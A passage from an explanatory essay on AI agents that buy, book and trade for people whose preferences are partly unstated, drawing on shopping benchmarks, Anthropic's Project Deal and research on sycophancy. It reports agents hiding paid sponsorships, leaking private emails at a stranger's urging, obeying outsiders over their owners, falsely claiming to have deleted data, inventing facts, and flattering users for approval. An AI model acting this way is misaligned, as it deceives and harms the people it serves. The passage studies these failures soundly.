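A money-back guarantee avoids this by letting the customer decide whether the result was right. A travel company could promise to refund part of the fare whenever a customer says that the assistant chose badly. Some customers would lie, so the company would have to limit the refunds. It would still lose money when its assistant missed a preference that nobody had written down, and it would learn about one of those preferences from every honest claim.

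A model's developer cares about its reputation, though the model itself does not. A model's record could also be far more informative than a mechanic's. Customers in the 2011 experiment knew only their own history with a seller, whereas a company can pool the results of millions of bookings made by the same model. Three things make the record less reliable. A developer can change the model without telling anyone, so last year's results may belong to a different system. Agents are also inconsistent. In tests of 14 leading agents cited by Cheong and colleagues, an agent that had solved a task often failed when it tried again. Finally, the record omits failures that customers don't notice.

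**Licensing.** The law requires someone who acts for a client to be as careful as a reasonable member of the same profession. Over decades, exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers have settled what that means for a surgeon or a broker. Nobody has settled it for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models, but Cheong and colleagues point out that a score doesn't define competent work for a court. A regulator could license the company that offers the service, as US law does with investment advisers. A licence for a travel assistant might reasonably require it to ask who is travelling, which a regulator can test without knowing anything about a particular traveller.

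The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act only for the client and take no secret commission. With an AI model, the company behind it may want the commission. Cheong and colleagues describe a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. An assistant like that could put the parent on the 5:50 flight because an airline had paid for the placement, and she would have no way to tell. The law can forbid the company to do this, much as it forbids a broker.

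Outsiders can also get an agent to act against its client's interests without offering it anything. In one case that Cheong and colleagues report, an agent handed over 124 emails containing private details after a stranger described the request as urgent. In another, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying somebody else, but obeyed without doing so. This again shows the gap between inferring what an owner wants and caring about it.

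The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies for an unreliable agent (incentives, monitoring and penalties) may not work on systems that act very fast, on a very large scale and for reasons that people can't interpret. His doubt applies most to remedies that need a person to follow each decision, and less to refunds and licences, which don't need that.

### Separate roles, and the collapse of Barings

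Patients sometimes get protection from a simpler arrangement, in which one person decides what they need and another sells it to them. Dulleck and colleagues cite a study of Japan, where many doctors both prescribe and dispense drugs, which found that doctors' profit margins influenced their prescriptions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer include the separation of diagnosis from treatment in their review of what affects behaviour in markets for credence goods.

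Separating roles doesn't depend on the delegate's feelings, so it can apply to an AI directly. One system can choose the flight while another, which earns nothing from the sale, looks for reasons to reject it. As with any check, the second system needs evidence that the first didn't use.

The best-known example of what happens without separation of duties is Barings, a 230-year-old London bank. Nick Leeson traded for the bank and also effectively controlled the office that recorded and settled his trades. Reporting lines were unclear, so nobody was plainly responsible for supervising him. He hid unauthorised trades and growing losses until the bank collapsed in 1995. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, notes that the inquiry blamed the bank's managers, who hadn't separated duties, acted on warnings or understood the business they had delegated.

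Leeson stood to lose his career and, as it turned out, his liberty. This made each trading loss harder to admit than the one before, so he kept trading in the hope of winning the money back instead of becoming careful. A system with nothing to lose would not have had that reason to hide the first trading loss, although it might have reported it wrongly. Cheong and colleagues, for example, describe an agent that assured people it had deleted some names from its memory when it had removed them from one file and still had them in the current session.

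Spinellis draws a general lesson about delegation from Barings. He thinks that much of the resistance to AI agents resembles a moral panic, and that people should ask the same questions about these agents that a manager should ask about any delegate: what the task is, what controls are in place and who remains accountable. Managers remain responsible for the work they delegate. He accepts that AI delegates differ from employees. They can turn one misunderstanding into thousands of identical errors, and they are less likely to hesitate over an instruction that is correct in form but absurd in context. The second difference matters more for unstated preferences, because managers often discover that they left something out when a clerk looks puzzled.

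He also advises organisations not to delegate important work whose quality nobody there can assess. If individuals followed the same advice, most people could not see a doctor. The driver can get round the problem by asking another mechanic to check whether the old part was worn out. An independent reviewer could likewise check much of an AI assistant's work, such as whether it found the lowest fare. But no reviewer can say how much an easier day is worth to the parent, so the assistant still has to ask her about that.

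## Shopping agents given orders with part of the order unsaid

An assistant can ask about a missing preference only if it detects that one is missing. To measure how often agents do this, researchers write shopping orders, withhold part of what the customer wants, and check whether the agent finds that part before it commits to a product. The researchers can grade the result because they know the whole order, but a real customer may not discover a mistake until the product arrives.

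### An order for a wireless charger

Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, generated 662 such orders from real Amazon listings and reviews. In one of them, a logistics coordinator in Chicago wants a wireless charger. He has twelve requirements, and the agent can find them in three places:

- His request contains eight, though it only implies some of them. He wants an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", for example, which the agent has to recognise as micro USB.
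- His saved profile contains two. The agent has to open it to learn that he wants a black charger that works with smartphones.
- He gives the last two, an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and a USB connection, only if the agent asks.

The agent can search the catalogue, read reviews and ask the user up to ten questions. It must recommend one product within 100 steps. Its instructions mention all three sources, so it has been warned that the user has more to tell.

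The coordinator is a script that looks for trigger words. If a question contains a word such as "stars" or "feedback", the script returns the requirement about ratings. If a question contains no trigger words, it returns a request to be more specific. The same question always gets the same answer, which makes models easy to compare, but a well-aimed question fails if it doesn't contain a trigger word. This happened to 24 of the 651 well-aimed questions that Du and colleagues checked.

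A program sets every requirement before a language model puts the order into words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then checks the agent's recommendation against each requirement separately. An answer is correct if it is the product that the researchers built the order around, or if it meets every requirement. Gemini's judgement rarely mattered, because 95.5% of the correct answers were that exact product.

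Gemini can check the recommendation because it has the full list, which the agent never sees. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) relies even less on a model's judgment. Its scoring software determines the contents of the customer's cart and compares them with a hidden target cart, and a model judges only questions of language. An agent with a real customer can use neither method, because nobody has written the list or specified the target cart.

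### What the seven models did

Accuracy in this table is the share of orders that the model got right. The next three columns show how many requirements its recommendations met, grouped by where each requirement was.

| Model | Accuracy | In the request | In the profile | Only if asked | Questions per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 3.8 |
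| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.6% | 83.5% | 57.3% | 59.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 2.0 |

The models did worse when more of an order's requirements were implied rather than stated. Their average accuracy was 51.8% on orders with at most one implied requirement, 36.1% with two, and 27.2% with three or more. Accuracy did not fall in the same way with the total number of requirements, averaging 34.8% on orders with eight or nine and 43.4% on those with eleven or more.

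All seven models also did worse on requirements that the request left out than on those it included. Almost every model opened the profile, so Du and colleagues conclude that the models had the information but failed to use it.

The models differed most in when and how often they asked the customer questions. GPT-5.4 asked at least one in every order, usually almost immediately. Opus 4.6 ran more than twice as many searches and seldom asked anything. When it did ask, it was typically halfway through the order. Yet the two models met nearly the same share of the requirements that a customer would reveal only if asked.

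Opus 4.6 could do this because a product that meets the stated requirements often meets the unstated ones too. If the agent finds the one charger that matches the coordinator's first ten requirements, that charger will have a USB connection whether or not the agent asks about it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the agent checked the unstated requirements. In a real shop, where nobody writes the order to fit a particular product, the stated requirements will less often lead to the right one.

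GPT-5.4 may have gained little from its questions because they came too early. An agent that hasn't looked at the catalogue has no information about which features distinguish the likely products. Du and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Even when agents had read a requirement, they sometimes recommended a product without evidence that it met the requirement. Some orders specify what reviewers should have said, such as that the charger works with the phone lying down. In 376 cases, an agent recommended a product that failed such a requirement, and in 190 of those it had found no reviews of the product.

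The coordinator can't look at the recommended charger and reject it. *RealWorldShop* (2026) criticises earlier shopping benchmarks because they reveal little about whether an agent can recover from a rejection or revise an assumption. An agent that guesses badly might still do well with a customer who corrects it.

Several of these models are out of date. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, Moonshot AI Kimi K3, and OpenAI GPT-5.5 and the first GPT-6 models. Du and colleagues give no scores for these newer models, but other researchers have tested some of them on a similar problem.

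### Details that only the user has

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven models, including Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented user, Jordan Avery. The agent receives a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done on the phone. Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. For example, when Jordan asks for a table at "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant that is, but only Jordan knows the time and the number of guests.

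Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It was right about 76.3% of the details that could be found in the log and 51.3% of those that only Jordan knew. All seven models had this weakness, and they asked few questions. Opus 5 asked about one question every three tasks, which covered 44% of the details it needed to ask about, and no other model covered more than 26%. About a third of Opus 5's questions were unnecessary.

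Ning and colleagues read the failed attempts of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Sometimes the agent realised that Jordan hadn't given a time and picked one anyway. Qwen often raised the idea of asking in its written reasoning, then justified a guess instead. In other cases the agent didn't notice that there was a choice, as when it was told to book a return trip and accepted the dates the app had already filled in. An agent that knows it is guessing could at least estimate how likely it is to be right, but it has no guess to check if it accepts a default without noticing the choice.

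Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as average when Jordan's usual choice was unavailable. Qwen got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% when it saw the fifty most relevant events. But with the full log, it asked about only 21.2% of the details that only Jordan knew, down from 33.6%. A long memory may make an assistant better at guessing but less likely to notice what the memory doesn't contain.

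The researchers then instructed two models to stop before each task, look for gaps that the log couldn't fill, and ask about them. Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the details that only Jordan knew, up from 26%, and completed 53.8% of tasks, up from 39.2%. However, only 42.5% of the things it asked for were details it needed, down from 60.4%. The instruction made the model ask more, but didn't make it better at recognizing real gaps.

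These failure rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see. The researchers chose answers that differed from the app's default where they could, so an agent that accepted the default was usually wrong, but in everyday use the default is often fine. Jordan is also only one invented person, played by Sonnet 5. The same model judged the results, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria compared.

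Asking can make a model's answer worse. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave small open models planning puzzles in which a person had mentioned only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the person expected them to follow, which contained clues to the other goals. When the prompt told them only to name the goals, none of the models asked anything. When the researchers had them ask first, the share of rover puzzles in which Qwen3.5-27B found the complete set of goals fell from 52% to 37%. Gemma 4 26B improved from 13% to 42% on puzzles about stacking blocks.

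Another language model played the person in these puzzles, and its answers were sometimes false. It might say that the list of goals was complete when it wasn't. Qwen also included goals the person didn't have in 36% of its answers after asking, up from 11% before it asked. A reply gives the model new evidence, but this helps only if the reply is accurate and the model interprets it correctly.

### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

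An assistant can also give too much weight to a preference it knows about. Suppose the coordinator likes jokes in his messages, and his assistant follows this preference when it writes to the tax office for him. He never said this applied only to messages to friends, because he thought that was obvious.

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models several stored preferences and a task to which only some of the preferences applied. When Gemma 4 31B only had to decide which preferences applied, it ruled out 99% of those that didn't in one dataset. When it wrote the reply directly, a model judge scored its use of the preferences that didn't apply at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

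To find out where this went wrong, the researchers had models state their decision and then write the reply. The decisions themselves got worse. A smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, had ruled out 84% of the misplaced preferences when it only had to decide, but ruled out 19% when it also had to answer. Jang and colleagues measured the model's leaning before it had written any of the reply, using

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

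The instruction to write a reply raised s for both suitable and misplaced preferences. An instruction to write a fixed sentence had little such effect. With the reply instruction, the models could still tell the two kinds of preference apart about as well as before, but they leaned towards using both. Subtracting the average rise from s made most of the models' decisions more accurate.

The model also did better when it decided in a separate call, before seeing the instruction to write. Gemma's score for using misplaced preferences fell from 9.4 to 1.1 on the same dataset. The gain was smaller when the models had to infer the preferences from an earlier conversation, where all four still scored between 4.9 and 6.2. A separate check by the same model can therefore correct this kind of mistake.

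### When none of the options fits

Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence is inconclusive, or that no product is suitable. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b could recognise such cases. All four models now have successors.

In one set of questions, the models chose between bundles of items for a customer who had ranked only single items. She may rank a laptop first without saying whether she would prefer it to twenty lower-ranked items together. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when the alternative was twenty other items, and usually didn't mention making any assumption.

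In another test, the models chose from a short menu of ways to allocate goods or pair people up. They had to find one that met a strict condition, such as that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners. When no option qualified, the models often chose one anyway, even though the menu included "none of the above". They never chose "none" when a valid option was present. These puzzles are more abstract than shopping, but a shopping agent with the same habit would buy the least bad of five chargers instead of reporting that none of them is right.

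Hosseini and colleagues also let the models write and run programs. This removed the mistakes that came from long lists, but every answer to the bundle questions was still wrong. The models had written their assumption into the program, which worked correctly and returned the answer the assumption implied.

### What a second pass can add

A model that reviews its own purchase has the same problem, because it brings its assumptions to the review. How much an approval is worth depends on how often the reviewer also approves wrong purchases. Let p be the chance that the purchase is right before the review, a the share of right purchases that the reviewer approves, and f the share of wrong ones that it approves. Then

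P(right | approved) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time and every reviewer approves 90% of right purchases.

| Reviewer | Wrong purchases approved | Chance of being right after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Shares all the agent's assumptions | 90% | 70% |
| Misses fewer than half of the errors | 43% | 83% |
| Knows what the customer wants | 5% | 98% |

The 43% figure was measured in another field, software design. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with the majority view of human annotators and found a false positive rate of 0.43, meaning that the model approved 43% of the cases most annotators had rejected. The newer GPT-5.5 agreed with people more closely, though still less than experts agreed with one another.

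To do better than the first row, a reviewer needs something the agent didn't use, such as new data about the product or the customer. The product page can confirm that a charger is black, but only the coordinator or his profile can confirm that he wants a black one. A receipt showing that he returned a white charger last year would also be a check, provided the agent hadn't already used it to make its choice.

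Asking the user is the most direct way to get new evidence, and an agent can do this by showing examples. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a travel agent can show the user one or two itineraries and ask for feedback. This helps with preferences that people can't put into words or don't form until they see the options. Some preferences in *AcCoRD* are flexible, so an agent that can't satisfy everything should find out what the user would give up.

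A separate judge can also help if it has information the agent lacks, such as which purchases similar customers returned. Adding more models with the same information helps much less. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used eight models to predict which of two ad-containing chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The best single model was right 48.1% of the time on one measure and 50.3% on the other. A majority vote of all eight scored 47.9% and 50.4%. A much smaller model further trained on preference data scored 50.5% and 55.8%, which suggests that better evidence about people helped more than adding seven models.

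Training can also bring a model into line with a standard that other models wrote. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on critiques of how well its reasoning served users' unstated goals. Language models had produced both the goals and the critiques. On test cases from the same collection, the trained model followed the user's preferences 84.7% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the untrained model reasoning step by step. The improvement was much smaller when the standard came from elsewhere. The trained model scored 68.8% against 62.5% on a separate benchmark, and averaged 3.92 against 3.72 when people rated conversations on a five-point scale.

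### Predicting one person's choice

A model judge that agrees with most people may still have little information about a particular customer. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) reports a test in which two of its authors chose between the same pairs of answers 204 times. They agreed in 142 comparisons, and a model judge picked their answer in 119 of these. In the 62 where they disagreed, it could match only one of them. On average, it agreed with each person about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the two agreed with each other.

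The judge's confidence mainly indicated how much people in general agree. The two authors agreed on 55% of the comparisons where its confidence was lowest and 82% where it was highest. A shopping agent could use such a score to decide when to ask the customer, since customers tend to differ when confidence is low. But the agent can't tell from a high score whether a particular customer is an exception.

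Individuals depart from the consensus fairly often. In the data behind *PersonaJudge* (2026), they did so in 20.2% of judgments about whether an answer was harmless and 23.3% of those about whether it was helpful. A judge that always predicted the consensus would be right nearly 80% of the time but wrong every time the individual differed. The relatives of stroke patients had the same trouble with unusual wishes. PersonaJudge uses examples of each person's earlier judgments to correctly predict some of the exceptions, which it could not do from the consensus alone.

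### What a question is worth

Since neither a second pass nor a judge can be sure about one customer, the agent has to decide when to ask. Suppose a right purchase is worth $20 to the coordinator, a wrong one costs him $30, and answering a question costs him $2 in time and annoyance. If the agent has a chance p of being right, buying now is worth on average

20p − 30(1 − p) = 50p − 30.

If his answer settles the matter, asking first is worth 20 − 2 = $18, whatever the agent believed beforehand.

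| Chance of being right | Buy now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$5 | $18 |
| 70% | $5 | $18 |
| 90% | $15 | $18 |
| 96% | $18 | $18 |
| 98% | $19 | $18 |

Asking the user is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than 96% sure that its choice is right. A purchase that a typical judge has approved has only an 83% chance of being right, so asking is still worthwhile then. If the agent can't ask, it should buy nothing when its chance of being right is below 60%, because the purchase would lose money on average.

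Many answers still leave the agent unsure what to buy. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 50 cents here, so a $2 question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a right purchase by more than four points. Unneeded questions raise the cost of each useful answer. When Sonnet 5 had to look for gaps before each task, it asked for about 2.4 details for every one it needed. Each useful answer then cost $4.70, so asking pays only when the agent is less than about 91% sure.

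The calculation depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. An agent that is 98% confident expects $19 from buying and $18 from asking, so it never asks. If it is in fact right 70% of the time, it earns an average of $5 per order, $13 less than it would have earned by asking. An equally accurate agent with a correct estimate of its error rate would ask and earn the $18.

Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in 1966, and later researchers applied it to clarifying questions. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler substitute. Before answering, its model scores the likely gap between the literal question and the real need from 0 to 1. For example, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether she is free to talk. A higher score lets the model look up more facts. This modestly improved how often its answers covered the unstated need. But the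 score was a poor guide to the value of a look-up, with a correlation of −0.33 where a well-calibrated score would have a positive one.

*Assistance games* build the value of asking into the agent's objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. The machine therefore does best by learning the person's preferences as it goes, and without any threat of punishment, it will ask whenever the expected improvement is worth more than the interruption.

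However, the machine has to be unsure about the right thing. A machine in an assistance game still calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs, so if it is certain that the coordinator wants micro USB, it expects to gain nothing by asking him. It also needs a correct assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want, which it can't learn from behaviour alone.

A developer can test an agent's confidence by having it ask customers about a random sample of orders, even when its confidence is high. Suppose it shows customers the planned purchase, with every default filled in, for 50 of 1,000 orders, at a total cost of $100. If its 98% confidence is accurate, about one of the 50 customers will object. If it is right only 70% of the time, about 15 would have reason to object, and the developer can lower the agent's confidence before it places the next thousand orders.

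## Agents that traded their owners' belongings

When an agent acts without asking, its owner can still judge the result afterwards. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how much owners notice when they judge trades of real goods. For a week in December 2025, AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who could not approve trades before they were final.

### How the market worked

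Each employee first talked to Anthropic's model Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the company later gave the agent's owner a gift card for $100, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they bargained in ordinary language. Afterwards the employees brought in their things and swapped them.

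Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants didn't know which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four. The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

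These were easy conditions for the agents. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, who probably forgive an AI's mistakes more readily than most people would. They traded with colleagues and spent money they had been given, and half the items sold for $12 or less. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It calls the project a pilot and doesn't recommend letting agents trade this way without supervision.

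### What the agents didn't know

One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. The choice matched his taste exactly, but few people want two identical snowboards, and only he could have said whether he wanted a spare. Asking him in an interview what he owned would have revealed the problem. A record of his past purchases might have revealed it too, but an agent could also take that record as proof that he likes this snowboard and buy it with more confidence.

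One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls after its owner, an employee called Mikaela, told it to spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. It offered $3 and wrote that "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility" were just what it would want. Mikaela's only condition was the price, so neither an interview question nor a purchase record could have revealed a mismatch. If she had privately hoped for a different gift, nobody else could have known. No one can check whether the balls suited the agent, because the only evidence is its own message, which took the phrase about orbs from the seller's advertisement.

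In another trade, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on a move to a new home that it had made up. More questions in the interview wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent invented a fact about its owner rather than missing a preference. The owner would have spotted the invention at once, and software could have flagged it by comparing the message with the interview. But the day with the dog went ahead, so an owner who judged only the outcome would have had no reason to complain.

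The interview revealed some preferences that no purchase record would contain. A participant named Mark asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how much a short interview leaves out. Employees each offered a book, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and ranked ten books by interest. Their agents ranked the same books and agreed with their owners on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because they traded badly.

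### Stronger and weaker agents

In the mixed markets of Project Deal, participants did better with Opus than with Haiku, completing about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, though part of this may be because Opus found better trading partners. At five or six trades per person, the difference in price comes to about $14. On a single item it could be larger. An employee called Celine sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when her agent used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku.

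Instructions about bargaining had much less effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Their satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the mixed markets, 28 people had Opus once and Haiku once. Without knowing which model had produced which result, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher.

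Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be right, but 28 people are too few to establish it. Even if seven in ten people preferred what Opus got them, a sample of this size would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. Some participants may also have noticed that they got less money and not minded. Someone who mainly wants to get rid of a broken bike, for example, has little reason to rank a market by its prices.

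### The deal the owner never sees

The survey showed Celine all four results. In an ordinary market, she would know only that her bike had sold for $38, not that another agent could have got $65. She could be satisfied with the sale and still have lost money. Her satisfaction would show that she didn't object to the deal she got, but it would be little evidence of whether her agent had missed better ones.

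Anthropic could measure the loss because the same items sold in several markets. A company with thousands of agents could do something similar, without asking any customers, by comparing the prices its agents get for similar goods. But suppose Celine would gladly have taken $30 from a colleague who had no other way to get to work. A price comparison would count that sale as a failure. The company depends on what she tells it to learn about such a preference, so her rating needs to reflect what she wanted.

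### When people reward agreement

Her rating becomes less reliable if the agent has learned to please her. Suppose she believes $40 is a good price for the bike. An agent that sold it for $38 could tell her she was about right, and she would probably rate it higher than one that told her she should have held out for more. *Sycophancy* is this tendency to agree with people or flatter them when the facts don't support it.

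In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the uninstructed one 60%, and the strongly agreeable one 9%. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the uninstructed one. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than any of the others.

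The accuracy scores and the satisfaction ratings came from different tasks, so they don't show that people preferred wrong answers. People may have rated the accurate version lower because it sounded colder. The extra flattery in the two agreeable versions didn't raise their ratings above the ordinary version's. Still, a developer who chose among the four by satisfaction alone would have rejected the most accurate one.

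Developers often do train models on approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with users who are mistaken. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user scores r₁ and every answer that corrects the user scores r₀. Then

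odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β(r₁ − r₀)),

where β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and agreement scores one point more than correction. Training raises its rate of agreement to 54% if β is 1, and to 76% if β is 2. If correction scores one point more, the rate falls to 14% when β is 1.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that didn't. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

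Other evidence suggests that approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human judgments. The answer people preferred was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three families of small open models through their training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Most of the tendency came from earlier stages, including training on example conversations. But larger models trained on people's preferences wrote many of those examples, so approval may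 have had an indirect effect.

A developer who wants to remove the habit needs to know where it comes from. The source makes no difference to Celine's rating, because a flattering report can win her approval however the agent learned to write one.

Knowing more about the owner may make this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The interviews in Project Deal gave each agent a profile of its owner. Those agents bargained with other agents, so they had little occasion to flatter their owners, but a commercial agent would also report back to its owner. The knowledge it needs to serve her unstated preferences may also lead it to tell her what she wants to hear.

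An owner may feel that her agent understands her, whether or not it does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week study with 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI. Compared with participants who used a neutral AI, those who used a sycophantic one came closer to preferring its advice over that of friends and family. This shift was linked to feeling understood, but not to feeling more certain. The link can't prove causation, but it suggests that a high rating may reflect how a conversation felt.

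### Asking again once the outcome is known

Feedback can improve if people give it later. The employees in Project Deal answered the survey before they had swapped anything, so they had not yet used the items their agents had traded for, such as a bike.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying the feedback used to train shopping assistants. They trained the assistants on judgments of which conversation had served a customer better, with a larger language model playing the customer. For one assistant, the judgments came right after the conversation, while for the other they came after a simulated outcome, such as the discovery that a new television lacked the resolution the customer needed. An assistant can raise its immediate rating by promising too much, but the simulated outcome depends on what the television can actually do.

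The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet. They rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
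| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the result | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value in the last row is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. On average, then, people would have done better to buy nothing than to follow the first assistant, though they at first rated the two assistants almost the same. The assistants were small, older models, and the advantage may be smaller for current ones.

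Learning the outcome helped these shoppers notice an unsuitable purchase, but not whether they had overpaid. Someone who bought the right television at twice the necessary price would still have been satisfied at the second rating. Shoppers could notice overpaying only if the shop also showed them what the alternatives cost.

The method also relied on a requirement that the researchers had written down. A simulated outcome can include the missing resolution because the researchers gave the simulator that requirement. It would leave out a preference that nobody had mentioned, such as a television light enough for one person to carry upstairs. A real customer would discover that preference when she tried to carry the television, and could report it if the shop asked her a week later.

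## A rule for when to hand a decision to an AI

People have to choose whether to delegate a decision before they get feedback on it. An AI will sometimes misjudge what a person wants, and a person deciding alone will sometimes get the facts wrong. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) worked out how a rational person would weigh these two risks. They start from the fact that people already hire financial advisers despite disliking the fees, because the advice is worth more than the fee.

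### Beliefs, values and reach

In their framework, a principal called Alice can make a decision herself or leave it to an agent called Bob. She is unsure how accurate his beliefs are, how closely his values match hers, and which options and situations are open to him (his *reach*). Herrmann and colleagues assume that Alice and Bob give every event a probability and every outcome a value, update correctly on evidence, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

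In one of the paper's examples, a box is equally likely to hold −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice can open it or leave it shut. Opening it earns her $2 on average, so she always does. Before deciding, Bob sees one of the two amounts the box does not hold. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut only after seeing $8, because the other two amounts average less than zero. His decisions would earn her $2.33 on average.

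But Bob's values differ from hers. Half the time he gets $4 more than Alice from opening the box, and half the time $3 less, so he opens some boxes she would want shut and leaves others she would want open. Her average falls to $1.92, slightly less than she makes alone. Bob's knowledge was worth 33 cents to her, but his different values cost her 42. (The paper's printed scores leave out two of Bob's successes, which makes the gap look larger.)

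A fee also counts against delegating. In another example, Herrmann and colleagues advise Alice to pay Bob $50 to decide about a box containing larger sums. But by their own list of outcomes, his decisions earn her only about $23 on average, so she should refuse.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

Alice might want an agent she can trust with any decision at all. If Bob shares her values, she should do this only if she *totally trusts* his beliefs, a result that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. Writing E_A for Alice's expectation and E_B for Bob's, total trust means that

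E_A[X | E_B(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. If she learns that Bob expects a trip to be worth at least €100 to her, she must then expect the same.

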